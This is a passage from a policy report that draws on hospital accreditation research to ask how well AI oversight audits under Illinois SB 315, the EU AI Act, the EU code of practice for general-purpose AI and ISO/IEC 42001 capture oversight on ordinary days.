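*Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) used electronic monitoring to follow hand hygiene on two transplant wards after human auditors had left, and also found that the effect was short-lived. An inspector's visit is therefore a poor way to change habits as well as to observe them.

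Auditors have tried to avoid the effect by concealing their purpose. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, based on interviews with hospital staff, describes how this tends to fail. One infection prevention specialist said that when auditors walked in, a nurse would go into the room where colleagues were doing rounds and tell them to wash their hands. Hospitals that used students as auditors had about a month before staff recognised them.

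The effect of being observed is stronger for some tasks than others. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, it depends on how often the occasion arises, how low compliance normally is and how easy it is to comply. Hand hygiene is needed often, is frequently skipped and takes seconds. Opening a patient's chart before accepting an AI recommendation is similar if physicians normally skip it. An auditor's presence may make a physician look at a recommendation for longer, but it can't make her better at recognising a wrong one.

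At the German dispensers, staff cleaned their hands more often under observation but used almost the same amount of sanitiser each time, 2.9 millilitres with an observer and 2.8 without. They already used about the recommended amount by habit, so an observer had little to change.

### Records before and after a survey

Patients' records cover every week of the accreditation cycle, and researchers can sample them long afterwards. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance*, Devkaran and O'Farrell (2014) followed a private 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi from January 2009 to December 2012. Joint Commission International, the Joint Commission's affiliate for other countries, surveyed the hospital in December 2009 on a date known in advance. Each month, physicians who did not know the study's aim checked a random 24 percent of discharged patients' records, about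 12,000 in all.

Devkaran and O'Farrell combined 23 measures into one score. Many of the measures recorded whether staff had completed a form or an assessment, such as consent for anaesthesia. The researchers fitted one straight line to the months before the survey and another to the months after it. The score rose by 2.19 percentage points per month before the survey and dropped by 3.95 points immediately afterwards (confidence interval 1.51 to 6.39).

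The paper then wrongly describes a further decrease of 2.16 points a month. In the equation, minus 2.16 is the change in slope, so the slope after the survey was 2.19 minus 2.16, or almost zero. A fall of 2.16 points a month would have taken nearly 78 points off the score in three years. Instead, the hospital lost a little of what it had gained, and its score levelled off about 20 points above where it had started.

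Performance on some tasks fell by more than the average. Completion of consent forms for anaesthesia and sedation fell by about 15 points after the survey, as did compliance with the "time-out", a pause before an operation when the team confirms that it has the right patient, procedure and site. Mortality did not change significantly at any stage.

A second analysis of the same hospital, *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, covers 27 measures. Its abstract reports that 74 percent of them improved significantly before the survey, but its results section reports that 74 percent were rising and only 48 percent rose significantly. A later review, *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, repeats the abstract's figure.

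Because this survey was announced in advance, the improvement over the year before it mostly reflects preparation. The drop afterwards may have occurred because preparation ended, because the surveyors left, or both, and monthly records can't separate these causes. The accreditor also required a four-month record of compliance before the survey, which gave the hospital a reason to improve its paperwork at least four months early. Requiring a longer record can therefore make preparation start earlier without eliminating it.

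*Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, by Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues, covers a larger, 650-bed public hospital in the same city over eight years and three surveys. Average compliance was 89.2 percent before the first survey and 95.2, 96.3 and 97.4 percent in the periods after the three surveys. Unlike at the smaller hospital, compliance did not drop significantly after any survey. It also did not rise before the second and third surveys, as it should have if staff had let standards slip between surveys and then hurried to restore them.

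This is the best evidence here that staged compliance can be avoided. Devkaran and colleagues argue that a hospital that builds the standards into its routine work doesn't need a last-minute effort. But scores above 95 percent leave little room for a visible rise or fall, and both studies depend on what staff wrote down. A physician can complete a consent form without explaining much to the patient. Neither study had a comparison hospital, and each had an author who worked for the organisation it examined.

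### Staffing on ordinary days

The number of people on duty is harder to judge from a visit, because an inspector sees only the shifts worked while she is there. American nursing homes used to report their own staffing levels to the government, but since 2016 CMS has collected their payroll data, which show staffing day by day.

Nursing home payroll data showed large daily swings in staffing, low staffing at weekends and many days well below the level that CMS expected, according to the Vanderbilt University Medical Center release *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). The homes' own figures for direct staffing time per resident were higher than the payroll figures 70 percent of the time, according to Kacik's *Nursing Home Staffing Levels Often Fall Below CMS Expectations* (2019). *'Like A Ghost Town'*, an earlier KFF Health News article on the payroll records,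 reports that on the worst-staffed days at an average facility, each person on duty cared for nearly twice as many residents as on the best-staffed days.

An inspector who came on a well-staffed weekday could count everyone correctly and still get the wrong idea of the home's weekend staffing. These findings illustrate how much staffing can vary in an ordinary week, and so how little an inspector can learn from one day even when nobody changes anything for the visit. They do not establish that homes add staff for inspections.

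The payroll data are useful partly because homes use payrolls to pay people, and an employee who worked on Sunday will complain if the record omits it. David Grabowski, one of the researchers, said in the McKnight's article *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* that most other quality measures on the government's comparison website still came from the homes. He said CMS rarely audited figures such as the rates of pressure ulcers and pain, so they were open to the same bias as the old staffing reports.

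### Evidence from before the auditor arrives

An auditor's visit can't change what people did last month, so evidence created before the visit is free of the observation effect, provided that nobody alters it afterwards. In the hospital with the sepsis tool, the software could record when a physician opened the patient's chart and when she accepted the recommendation. In the AI company, the monitoring system could record how long an engineer spent on each flag before closing it.

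The auditor can also use such records to measure the observation effect. Suppose physicians opened the chart for 90 percent of recommendations during the audit and 60 percent in the previous month. If the patients and workload were similar, the 30-point difference is an estimate of how much the audit changed the physicians' behavior, and 60 percent is the better guide to ordinary days. Rahe and colleagues made essentially this comparison with their dispensers.

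The preparation effect can also influence earlier evidence. If the operator knew the audit date, or knew that the auditor would ask for the last four months, it could have told its reviewers to take more care from the start of that period. Older records can also have the kind of bias Grabowski described. A monthly summary that an operator wrote for its regulator long before a visit may be as flattering as anything the operator says during the visit. The auditor learns more from entries that the software made automatically as reviewers worked.

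## Whether accreditation tracks patient outcomes

Records from before an inspection can show whether staff did their work on ordinary days, but not whether that work helped patients. To find out, researchers have compared deaths, readmissions and patients' opinions at hospitals with different inspection results.

Accreditation can predict good outcomes without causing them. If rich hospitals have better results and also seek accreditation more often, a pass helps a patient choose a hospital even if accreditation improves nothing. The prediction is enough for the patient, but a government deciding whether to require accreditation wants to know whether it improves outcomes. Like the patient, someone reading the result of an AI audit usually wants to know what a pass predicts.

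### Why a pass may predict little

Healthcare quality researchers distinguish structure (what a hospital has, such as staff, equipment and policies), process (what staff do) and outcome (what happens to patients). Surveys cover mostly structure and process. A surveyor can confirm that a hospital has a policy on falls and that nurses completed a risk assessment for every patient. These measures will reduce falls only if the assessments correctly identify the patients at risk and nurses then act to protect them.

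Accreditors often assume, without much research, that accreditation tracks patient outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the evidence cited for recent Joint Commission standards was seldom of high quality, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The evidence base for US joint commission hospital accreditation standards* (2022). A standard can be sensible without a trial to support it, but a hospital that meets many untested standards isn't necessarily safer than one that misses a few of them.

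A pass also carries little information if nearly every hospital gets one. All 31 hospitals in a large Danish study described below were eventually accredited. In South Korea, researchers dropped one of the four areas of the national standards from their analysis because almost every hospital had met it.

Differences in hospitals' wealth can make accreditation look more useful than it is. Advisory Board (2018) reports that Ashish Jha, a health policy researcher at Harvard, said wealthy, big hospitals were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation. *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care*, by Kato and Zikos, cites earlier research that high fees made rural hospitals less likely to seek accreditation. Better results at accredited hospitals could therefore come from their budgets.

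### Accredited and state-surveyed hospitals in the United States

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa, Jha and colleagues, 2018) is the largest American comparison of accredited and state-surveyed hospitals. It used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions to 4,400 hospitals in 2014. Private bodies had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies surveyed the other 1,063. The patients were 65 or older and had one of 15 common medical conditions or one of six operations.

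The researchers compared hospitals within the same region. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and eligibility for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. They also adjusted for each hospital's size, ownership, teaching status and location.

| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-surveyed | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
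| Death, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmission, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | under 0.001 |
| Readmission, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |

Making four comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by accident, so Lam and colleagues set the threshold for each at 0.0125, a quarter of the usual 0.05. The difference in medical readmissions met that threshold, but the other three, including the difference in medical mortality, did not.

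Mortality may still have differed. The best estimate is one fewer death per 250 medical admissions at accredited hospitals, with a confidence interval of one in 1,000 to one in 125. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with 2015 data, mortality and readmissions were similar in the two groups.

Patients rated the state-surveyed hospitals slightly higher than the accredited ones, at 3.4 stars out of five against 3.2. The state-surveyed hospitals did better on communication with doctors and nurses, cleanliness and quiet. Only about three in ten patients who received the questionnaire returned it.

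Inspectors checked both groups of hospitals against the federal rules, and Lam and colleagues describe state surveys as annual and unannounced. The study therefore compares two inspection regimes and has no uninspected group. Similar outcomes could mean that both regimes protect patients equally well or that neither protects them much. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), a summary of the research, raises the possibility that the two regimes have converged in their methods and effectiveness.

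Some surveys in the data took place as late as 2017, after the deaths the researchers counted. To check whether this mattered, Lam and colleagues looked at 2015 outcomes for hospitals accredited in 2014. They again found similar mortality and readmission rates at accredited and state-surveyed hospitals.

### The Joint Commission's reply

Jha wrote that "accredited hospitals do not seem to be providing better care". Porter's *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* describes the Joint Commission's formal response, in which its president, Mark Chassin, and its head of quality evaluation, David Baker, objected that the accredited and state-surveyed hospitals were radically different. Ninety-three percent of the state-surveyed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, while about two thirds of the accredited ones had more. Large hospitals tend to treat sicker patients, and the researchers had no data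 on how severe each patient's illness was.

Pellegrini (2019) repeats these objections in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column for the American College of Surgeons. He adds that 216 of the hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission were major teaching hospitals, compared with none of the state-surveyed hospitals.

Adjusting for size and teaching status only partly answers this. Just four state-surveyed hospitals had 400 beds or more, so there was almost nothing to compare the largest accredited hospitals with. Medicare bills list diagnoses such as pneumonia and diabetes but not how ill the patient was on arrival. If accredited hospitals received sicker patients, the study would have understated their advantage, but if they also had more money, it would have overstated what accreditation contributed. Nobody has measured which bias was larger.

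The criticism of the surgical result is stronger. More than 80 percent of the operations at state-surveyed hospitals were hip replacements, according to Baker and Chassin, and many of these hospitals did not perform some of the other procedures. The identical 2.4 percent figures are therefore weak evidence about heart or lung surgery.

The Joint Commission also argued that the study's figures favoured accreditation. It applied them to about 3 million medical admissions at its hospitals and estimated 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. The estimate for deaths is 0.4 percent of 3 million, and the confidence interval gives a range of 3,000 to 24,000. These are lives saved by accreditation only if accreditation caused the whole difference. Pellegrini writes that the mismatch between the groups "eliminates any chance of valid results". If so, the same comparison can't support a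 claim of 12,000 fewer deaths.

Comparing hospitals that have different accreditors reduces the problem of differences in hospital size. Lam and colleagues found medical mortality of 10.1 percent at Joint Commission hospitals and 10.3 percent at those with other accreditors, and chance could easily explain the difference. Kato and Zikos compared 2,764 hospitals and, after adjusting for hospital characteristics, found that the choice of accreditor was linked to only one outcome. The death rate from chronic lung disease was about 0.2 percentage points higher at hospitals accredited by DNV, the Joint Commission's main competitor.

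The most recent comparison, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026), covers 1,043 hospitals with at least 250 beds, of which 97 used DNV and the rest the Joint Commission. Although DNV inspects every year and the Joint Commission about every three years, the two groups did not differ significantly on 23 of 24 measures. The exception was mortality from heart failure, which was 11.1 percent in Joint Commission hospitals and 11.7 percent in DNV hospitals. With 24 tests at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. Kayfes did not adjust for differences between the hospitals beyond the risk adjustment already in the government's figures.

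### Danish hospitals with high and low grades

Denmark provides better evidence that inspection results can predict deaths. Its accreditor, IKAS, graded hospitals, so researchers could compare good results with poorer ones instead of comparing a pass with a different kind of inspection. *Hospital accreditation*, Falstie-Jensen's doctoral thesis from Aarhus University, reports that 11 hospitals were fully accredited at the first decision and 20 were partially accredited. Fully accredited hospitals fell short on at most one standard, and partially accredited hospitals fell short on 2 to 22.

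The thesis covers 276,980 patients across 80 diagnoses. Within 30 days of admission, 4.14 percent had died at the fully accredited hospitals and 4.28 percent at the others, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, other illnesses, marital status and whether the admission was an emergency, the odds of death were 17 percent lower at the fully accredited hospitals, with a confidence interval from 4 to 28 percent.

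The finding depends heavily on this adjustment. The finding may be right if the fully accredited hospitals treated higher-risk patients and still had slightly fewer deaths. But hospitals that do well on accreditation may record patients' illnesses more thoroughly. Their patients would then look sicker in the records, and the adjustment would make the hospitals' results look better than they were.

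Results for individual standards suggest that meeting them involved more than paperwork. One standard required staff to watch for dangerous signs in a patient's condition and act on them. Among 37,464 patients with acute critical illnesses, whom such a standard ought to help most, the odds of death were about half as high at hospitals that met it. However, only three hospitals had failed it, so something else about those three could explain the result. Meeting another standard, on reacting promptly to test results, made no clear difference to mortality.

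IKAS accredited all 31 hospitals after follow-up visits or extra documents, so a patient could have used the grade at the first decision, but not the final status, to choose between them. That grade came from an announced survey, so advance notice had not removed every real difference between the hospitals. Falstie-Jensen had worked for IKAS, which also helped pay for the research.

*Consecutive cycles of hospital accreditation* (Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen, 2018) compared hospitals that had high compliance in two consecutive rounds with hospitals that had low compliance in both. Mortality was 3.95 percent at the high-compliance hospitals and 4.39 percent at the low-compliance hospitals. After adjustment, the odds of death were 26 percent higher at the low-compliance hospitals (confidence interval 11 to 43 percent). Neither this study nor the thesis found a difference in readmissions.

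If better compliance saves lives, it should do so by improving care, but the Danish evidence on care is less consistent. In *Compliance with accreditation and recommended hospital care*, Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and colleagues (2017) found that after the first round, patients at fully accredited hospitals received 89.5 percent of the care that clinical guidelines recommended, compared with 88.1 percent at partially accredited ones. The difference was just significant after adjustment.

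In *Consecutive cycles of accreditation and quality of in-hospital care*, the same research group, Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen, then compared 12 hospitals with high compliance over two rounds and 14 with low compliance. This time they found no significant difference in recommended care, although there was one in the second round alone. The care measures covered five conditions and the mortality data covered 80 diagnoses, so better care for other patients might explain the lower mortality. Another possible explanation is that well-run hospitals do well in surveys and also keep more patients alive for reasons that the standards do not mention.

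### Outcomes before and after accreditation

Comparing a hospital's outcomes before and after accreditation controls for lasting differences between hospitals, such as location, but not for other things that changed in the meantime.

Chun, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, followed 183 South Korean hospitals that gained accreditation in 2014. They counted deaths within 30 days among patients with heart attacks, ischaemic strokes (caused by a blocked artery) and haemorrhagic strokes (caused by bleeding).

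| Deaths within 30 days | Third year before | Second year before | Last year before | First year after | Second year after | Third year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 7.58% | 7.39% | 7.34% | 6.54% | 5.64% | 6.27% |
| Ischaemic stroke | 4.58% | 4.79% | 4.54% | 4.16% | 3.65% | 3.65% |
| Haemorrhagic stroke | 20.51% | 17.94% | 17.40% | 17.33% | 15.75% | 14.61% |

The death rate for haemorrhagic stroke had already fallen by three percentage points before accreditation and barely changed in the first year after it. The rates for heart attack and ischaemic stroke were fairly steady beforehand and then dropped, which fits better with an effect of accreditation. But a new treatment or a national campaign could also explain the drop, and the study included no unaccredited hospitals for comparison.

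The share of heart attack patients aged 65 and over also fell, from 50 percent before accreditation to 45 percent afterwards, and the rates in the table are not adjusted for age. One of the researchers worked for the Korean accreditor.

The same three researchers later compared heart attack patients at 183 accredited and 169 nonaccredited hospitals in *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* (Lee, Chun and Lee, 2021). Mortality was 1.51 percent at the accredited hospitals and 3.29 percent at the others. The accredited hospitals also had twice as many doctors per bed. Their patients' odds of death were about 55 percent lower before adjustment, but only about 15 percent lower after adjusting for staffing and other factors. Readmissions were no better at the accredited hospitals, and patients stayed longer. Mortality in both groups was far below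 the 6 to 7 percent reported for the same disease in the researchers' earlier paper, and they do not explain the difference.

Studies that follow accredited and unaccredited hospitals over the same years can account for general trends and for lasting differences between the hospitals. *Accreditation and improvement in process quality of care* (Bogh, Falstie-Jensen and colleagues, 2015) compared Danish hospitals that had sought accreditation from one of two foreign bodies with hospitals that had no accreditation. Scores for recommended care rose by 9.9 percent in the first group and 13.7 percent in the second. Some of that difference might arise because hospitals that start from a lower level have more room to improve.

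Bogh and colleagues also studied Denmark's national programme, using a stepped-wedge design, in which hospitals enter a programme at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. According to *Improvements to hospital care during accreditation process leads to increased outcomes* in Becker's ASC Review, care improved while hospitals were going through accreditation, then declined afterwards, though not to its original level. The private hospital in Abu Dhabi followed a similar pattern, and both results concern care rather than deaths.

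### The Mexican evaluation

Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, analysed records from Mexico's public general hospitals for 2000 to 2017. By 2017, 542 of the 962 hospitals were accredited. The government had introduced accreditation to make sure hospitals met minimum requirements before treating patients under Seguro Popular, a public insurance scheme. Only accredited hospitals could receive the scheme's money.

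The researchers compared each hospital's results before and after accreditation, allowing for trends elsewhere. They also combined the accredited hospitals into one group and compared its monthly results with those of a matched unaccredited group.

Neither method showed a general improvement. In the hospital-by-hospital analysis, deaths in health ministry hospitals rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation, about a tenth of the average rate there. Deaths from diabetes also rose, while bloodstream infections acquired alongside another illness fell. The comparison of groups did not confirm the fall in infections. It showed no significant change in overall mortality, but it also showed more deaths from diabetes.

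The paper's statistical results also show that overall mortality across all public hospitals fell more slowly after accreditation. The paper describes this as an upward trend of 0.34 deaths per 1,000 discharges a year, but 0.34 is the change in the trend. Mortality at these hospitals had been falling faster than elsewhere before accreditation, and adding the change to the earlier trend leaves it still falling slightly.

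Why some death rates rose is unclear. Accredited hospitals may have attracted sicker patients because they had better equipment. Gutiérrez and colleagues doubt this, partly because heart attack death rates also rose and a heart attack is severe by definition. But some heart attacks are much more dangerous than others, so sicker patients could still explain the rise.

A more direct reason accreditation might not have helped is that some hospitals may have staged their compliance. Gutiérrez and colleagues cite interview research suggesting that some hospitals passed by using mobile equipment and staff or by sharing them with other hospitals. A surveyor could accurately record that a hospital had a ventilator even if it would be gone the following week. Accreditation also didn't guarantee a hospital extra money, because the insurance funds went to state governments.

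Mexico's system combined accreditation with licensing, and its hospitals were short of funds, so the result may not apply to richer countries. The study is still among the better tests of whether accreditation reduces deaths, because it covers many hospitals over many years and has a comparison group.

### Adding up the studies

Reviews of the whole literature seem more favourable. Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, screened 17,830 publications and included 76 studies. Leaving out the poor-quality studies, they counted 15 with a positive effect on clinical outcomes, 5 with no effect and none with a negative effect.

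However, the review's clinical outcomes include length of stay, for which the results were consistently good. The results for mortality were mixed, and all the studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality came from two programmes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's. The review found no link between accreditation and readmission within 30 days, and only 3 of 12 adequate studies of patients' satisfaction and experience were positive. The review's lead author worked for Saudi Arabia's accreditor.

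In the Joint Commission's own count of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, 135 favoured accreditation or certification and 4 were negative, according to Pellegrini. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) is one of the favourable studies, and most of its authors worked for the Joint Commission. According to Kato and Zikos's summary, it found that accredited hospitals did better on measures of recommended care by 2008 and had improved more since 2004. Even if correct, this result does not show that fewer patients died.

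Counting studies gives a before-and-after study of one hospital the same weight as a comparison of thousands. In the review by Hussein and colleagues, 21 of the 76 studies covered a single hospital and only one was a randomised trial. Hospitals and accreditors may also be less keen to publish disappointing results. More recent reviews can have the same weakness. Kanyal and Ghewade (2025) reviewed research on India's national programme in *Evaluating quality improvement in tertiary care hospital before and after NABH accreditation* and reached a favourable conclusion, which EMJ reported in *Accreditation drives better safety and care in hospitals*. A before-and-after comparison can't by itself separate the effect of accreditation from other improvements in Indian hospitals over the same years.

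The most informative studies of whether accreditation causes better outcomes follow hospitals with and without it over time, but there are few of them and their findings disagree. The Mexican study found no general benefit, one Danish study found more improvement without accreditation, and the other Danish study found a gain in care that partly faded. Brubakk, Vist and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*, observed that accreditation kept spreading despite sparse evidence that it worked, and later research has not changed that picture much.

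On the separate question of whether a result predicts outcomes, the Danish studies of grades deserve the most weight. They cover almost all of the country's public hospitals and adjust for differences between patients, but not for how well resourced each hospital was. Leaving out that adjustment suits a patient's purposes, because a patient benefits from a better-resourced hospital whether or not accreditation contributed to it. The Danish studies suggest that a detailed grade modestly predicts mortality. The American studies suggest that the identity of a hospital's accreditor, or the fact that a state agency surveyed it instead, predicts very little on its own.

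### Outcome measures in an audit

An auditor can be right that an organisation meets every standard and still know little about its outcomes. A validation survey, in which a second body checks the first one's findings, can reveal careless inspectors, but it can't make up for standards that have little to do with safety. So the auditor needs to measure outcomes separately.

Mortality is usually the wrong measure for auditing one organisation. The fall in mortality during survey weeks suggests that what staff do affects it, but the differences are small. A researcher needs about 90,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between mortality rates of 10.6 and 10.2 percent. A single hospital using a sepsis tool would take decades to see that many cases.

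A more practical measure is closer to the oversight's purpose. In the sepsis example, the auditor could count how many of the tool's wrong recommendations physicians acted on. Specialists who had not seen the physicians' decisions would need to judge which recommendations were wrong, using what later became known about each patient. Physicians' rejection rate alone is not enough, because if one in ten recommendations is wrong, a physician who rejects one in ten at random has the same rate as one who rejects only the wrong ones.

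The AI developer has a similar problem with its monitoring program. The number of harmful actions that engineers stopped does not show how many went unnoticed, so the auditor needs a way to find harmful actions without relying on the monitor's flags.

The Danish results are also a reason for AI auditors to publish more than whether an operator passed. If an auditor lists which standards an operator failed at first and how badly, outsiders can later check which of those failures were associated with real harm. They can't do this if they only see that every operator ended up with the same certificate.

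## What AI audits examine now

An auditor needs evidence from ordinary days to judge how AI oversight works on those days, but AI laws and certification schemes rarely require anyone to collect it. Under most of them, someone reads documents or tests a system at a time the operator chose or agreed to, and a pass does not certify good oversight throughout the year.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies that build the most advanced AI models. California and New York already regulate how these companies disclose their safety practices, but neither state requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move beyond developers'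 self-reporting to outside verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires every "large frontier developer" to hire a third-party auditor each year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. A company qualifies if it has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

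The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements for its safety framework, a document describing how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must publish, implement and comply with the framework.

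An Illinois audit can examine the work of the engineer who reviews flags from a monitoring program, but how much it can check depends on what the developer promised in its framework. An auditor can check whether engineers kept a promise to review every flag within a day, but has little to check if the framework promises only "appropriate monitoring". The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one, which gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises.

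The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removing documents. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder to work through thousands of review records or have a colleague check the analysis. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to question reviewers, watch them work or test the monitoring program.

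It also has no rule on how much notice the developer gets, how the auditor picks cases or which months the audit must cover. The developer hires the auditor, so the two will presumably agree on dates, which gives the developer time to prepare. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A careful auditor could take this to require a random sample of flags from the whole year, but a less careful one could read the framework, talk to a few senior managers and report that the developer had substantially complied.

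Readers may be able to tell from the report which kind of audit was done. The report must describe the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed, list any material deviations from the act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety. If developers redact lightly, outsiders will learn much more from these reports than from a certificate.

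### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, or are such products themselves. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for both groups, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

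A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before its provider can sell it. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without outside review. Its staff check that the company has a suitable quality management system, that the technical documentation shows the system meets the requirements, and that the company designed the system as the documentation describes. The provider then signs a declaration that the system complies. Systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits need an outside assessment unless the provider has applied the relevant official standards in full.

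AI in a regulated product is assessed under that product's procedure, which may involve a "notified body", a certifier that a national authority has approved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the deadlines, rewrote these rules. The assessment must now cover the AI Act's requirements and the provider's quality management system. A notified body can ask for more evidence, and it can run its own tests if it doubts the provider's. It can also examine the data used to train the system and, if other checks are not enough, the model itself. After approval, it audits the quality management system periodically.

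A manufacturer can avoid the notified body if the law on its product already allows self-assessment and the manufacturer has applied official standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. Only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so few manufacturers could have used this option.

The assessment mainly shows how a system is designed, whoever carries it out. The AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and an assessor could object to sepsis software that lets a physician accept a recommendation without seeing the data behind it. But the first assessment happens before any hospital has bought the software, so it can't show how physicians use it. Later audits cover the company that makes the software.

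The hospital itself must assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but no one has to certify that it does so. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### EU inspections without notice

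EU authorities can also inspect a company after a system is on the market. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, can carry out "unannounced on-site inspections" under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Since 27 July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, has had the same power over some AI systems.

AI Office officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records on any medium, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They may seal rooms and records during the inspection, and can call on the police if a company obstructs them. The Office may also bring in outside auditors and order a company to preserve data. If a company refuses a formally ordered inspection, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover for each day the refusal continues.

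These powers are stronger than any an Illinois auditor will have, and they would let an inspector ask an engineer to open the queue of flags on an ordinary day. The AI Office can use them only for systems, such as chatbots, that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They do not cover AI in regulated products. The articles concern AI systems, although *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, describes the powers as applying to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission supervises the models themselves under separate rules.

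Officials may enter only premises in the EU, and several of the largest developers have their headquarters and much of their safety staff in the United States. The AI Office can inspect remotely, but the company has to open a connection, which gives it a little warning.

Companies may also get some warning from the legal procedure. The AI Office must inform the company when it opens a formal investigation, tell the national authority before it inspects, and first get a court's permission to enter where national law requires it. But it can inspect before opening an investigation, so a surprise inspection remains possible.

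Neither regulation requires routine surprise inspections, so an operator could go years without a visit. Authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Some product laws also require periodic visits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The inspector visits the company that makes the sepsis tool, not the emergency department where physicians use it.

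### The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had their own obligations under the AI Act. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet them. According to the European Parliament timeline, following the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies. Only official standards could do that, and the Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026.

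The code's chapter on safety and security covers the models that pose the greatest risks. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, the developer submits a report on the model's risks and the safeguards against them. The developer later reviews whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate.

The code also calls for independent evaluators to test these models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The tests usually take place around a release, so their timing depends largely on the developer's schedule. They can reveal that a model will help someone build a weapon, or that a filter fails to stop it, but they don't show whether engineers read the monitor's flags in the months afterwards.

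The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can require documents from a developer and evaluate a model directly, so it can check the developer's test results. Checking the developer's staff would require records of their daily work, which a model report does not have to include.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

An organisation that builds or uses AI can seek voluntary certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. It requires the organisation to assess risks, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation decides which it needs and must justify leaving any out.

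A private certifier audits the organisation in two stages. In the first, the auditors review its documents and decide whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff, examine records and check whether the organisation has put its system into practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, requires them to agree audit dates with the client in advance. They may visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint, follow up a suspension or respond to a major change. Normally, though, an organisation knows the date and can prepare, as hospitals do for an announced survey.

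The second stage can produce some evidence of operating effectiveness. If the sepsis hospital's policy is to review a sample of accepted recommendations every month, the auditors can ask for the last six reviews. The hospital decides whether to set targets for how often physicians must open the chart or how many wrong recommendations they should catch, because the standard does not prescribe any.

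A certificate therefore confirms that an organisation's management system meets the standard within a stated scope, not that any AI system is safe. The scope matters because it may cover only one product or department. A developer could truthfully advertise a certificate that covers its public chatbot even though no certifier has examined how it manages the models its engineers use internally.

### AI in accredited hospitals

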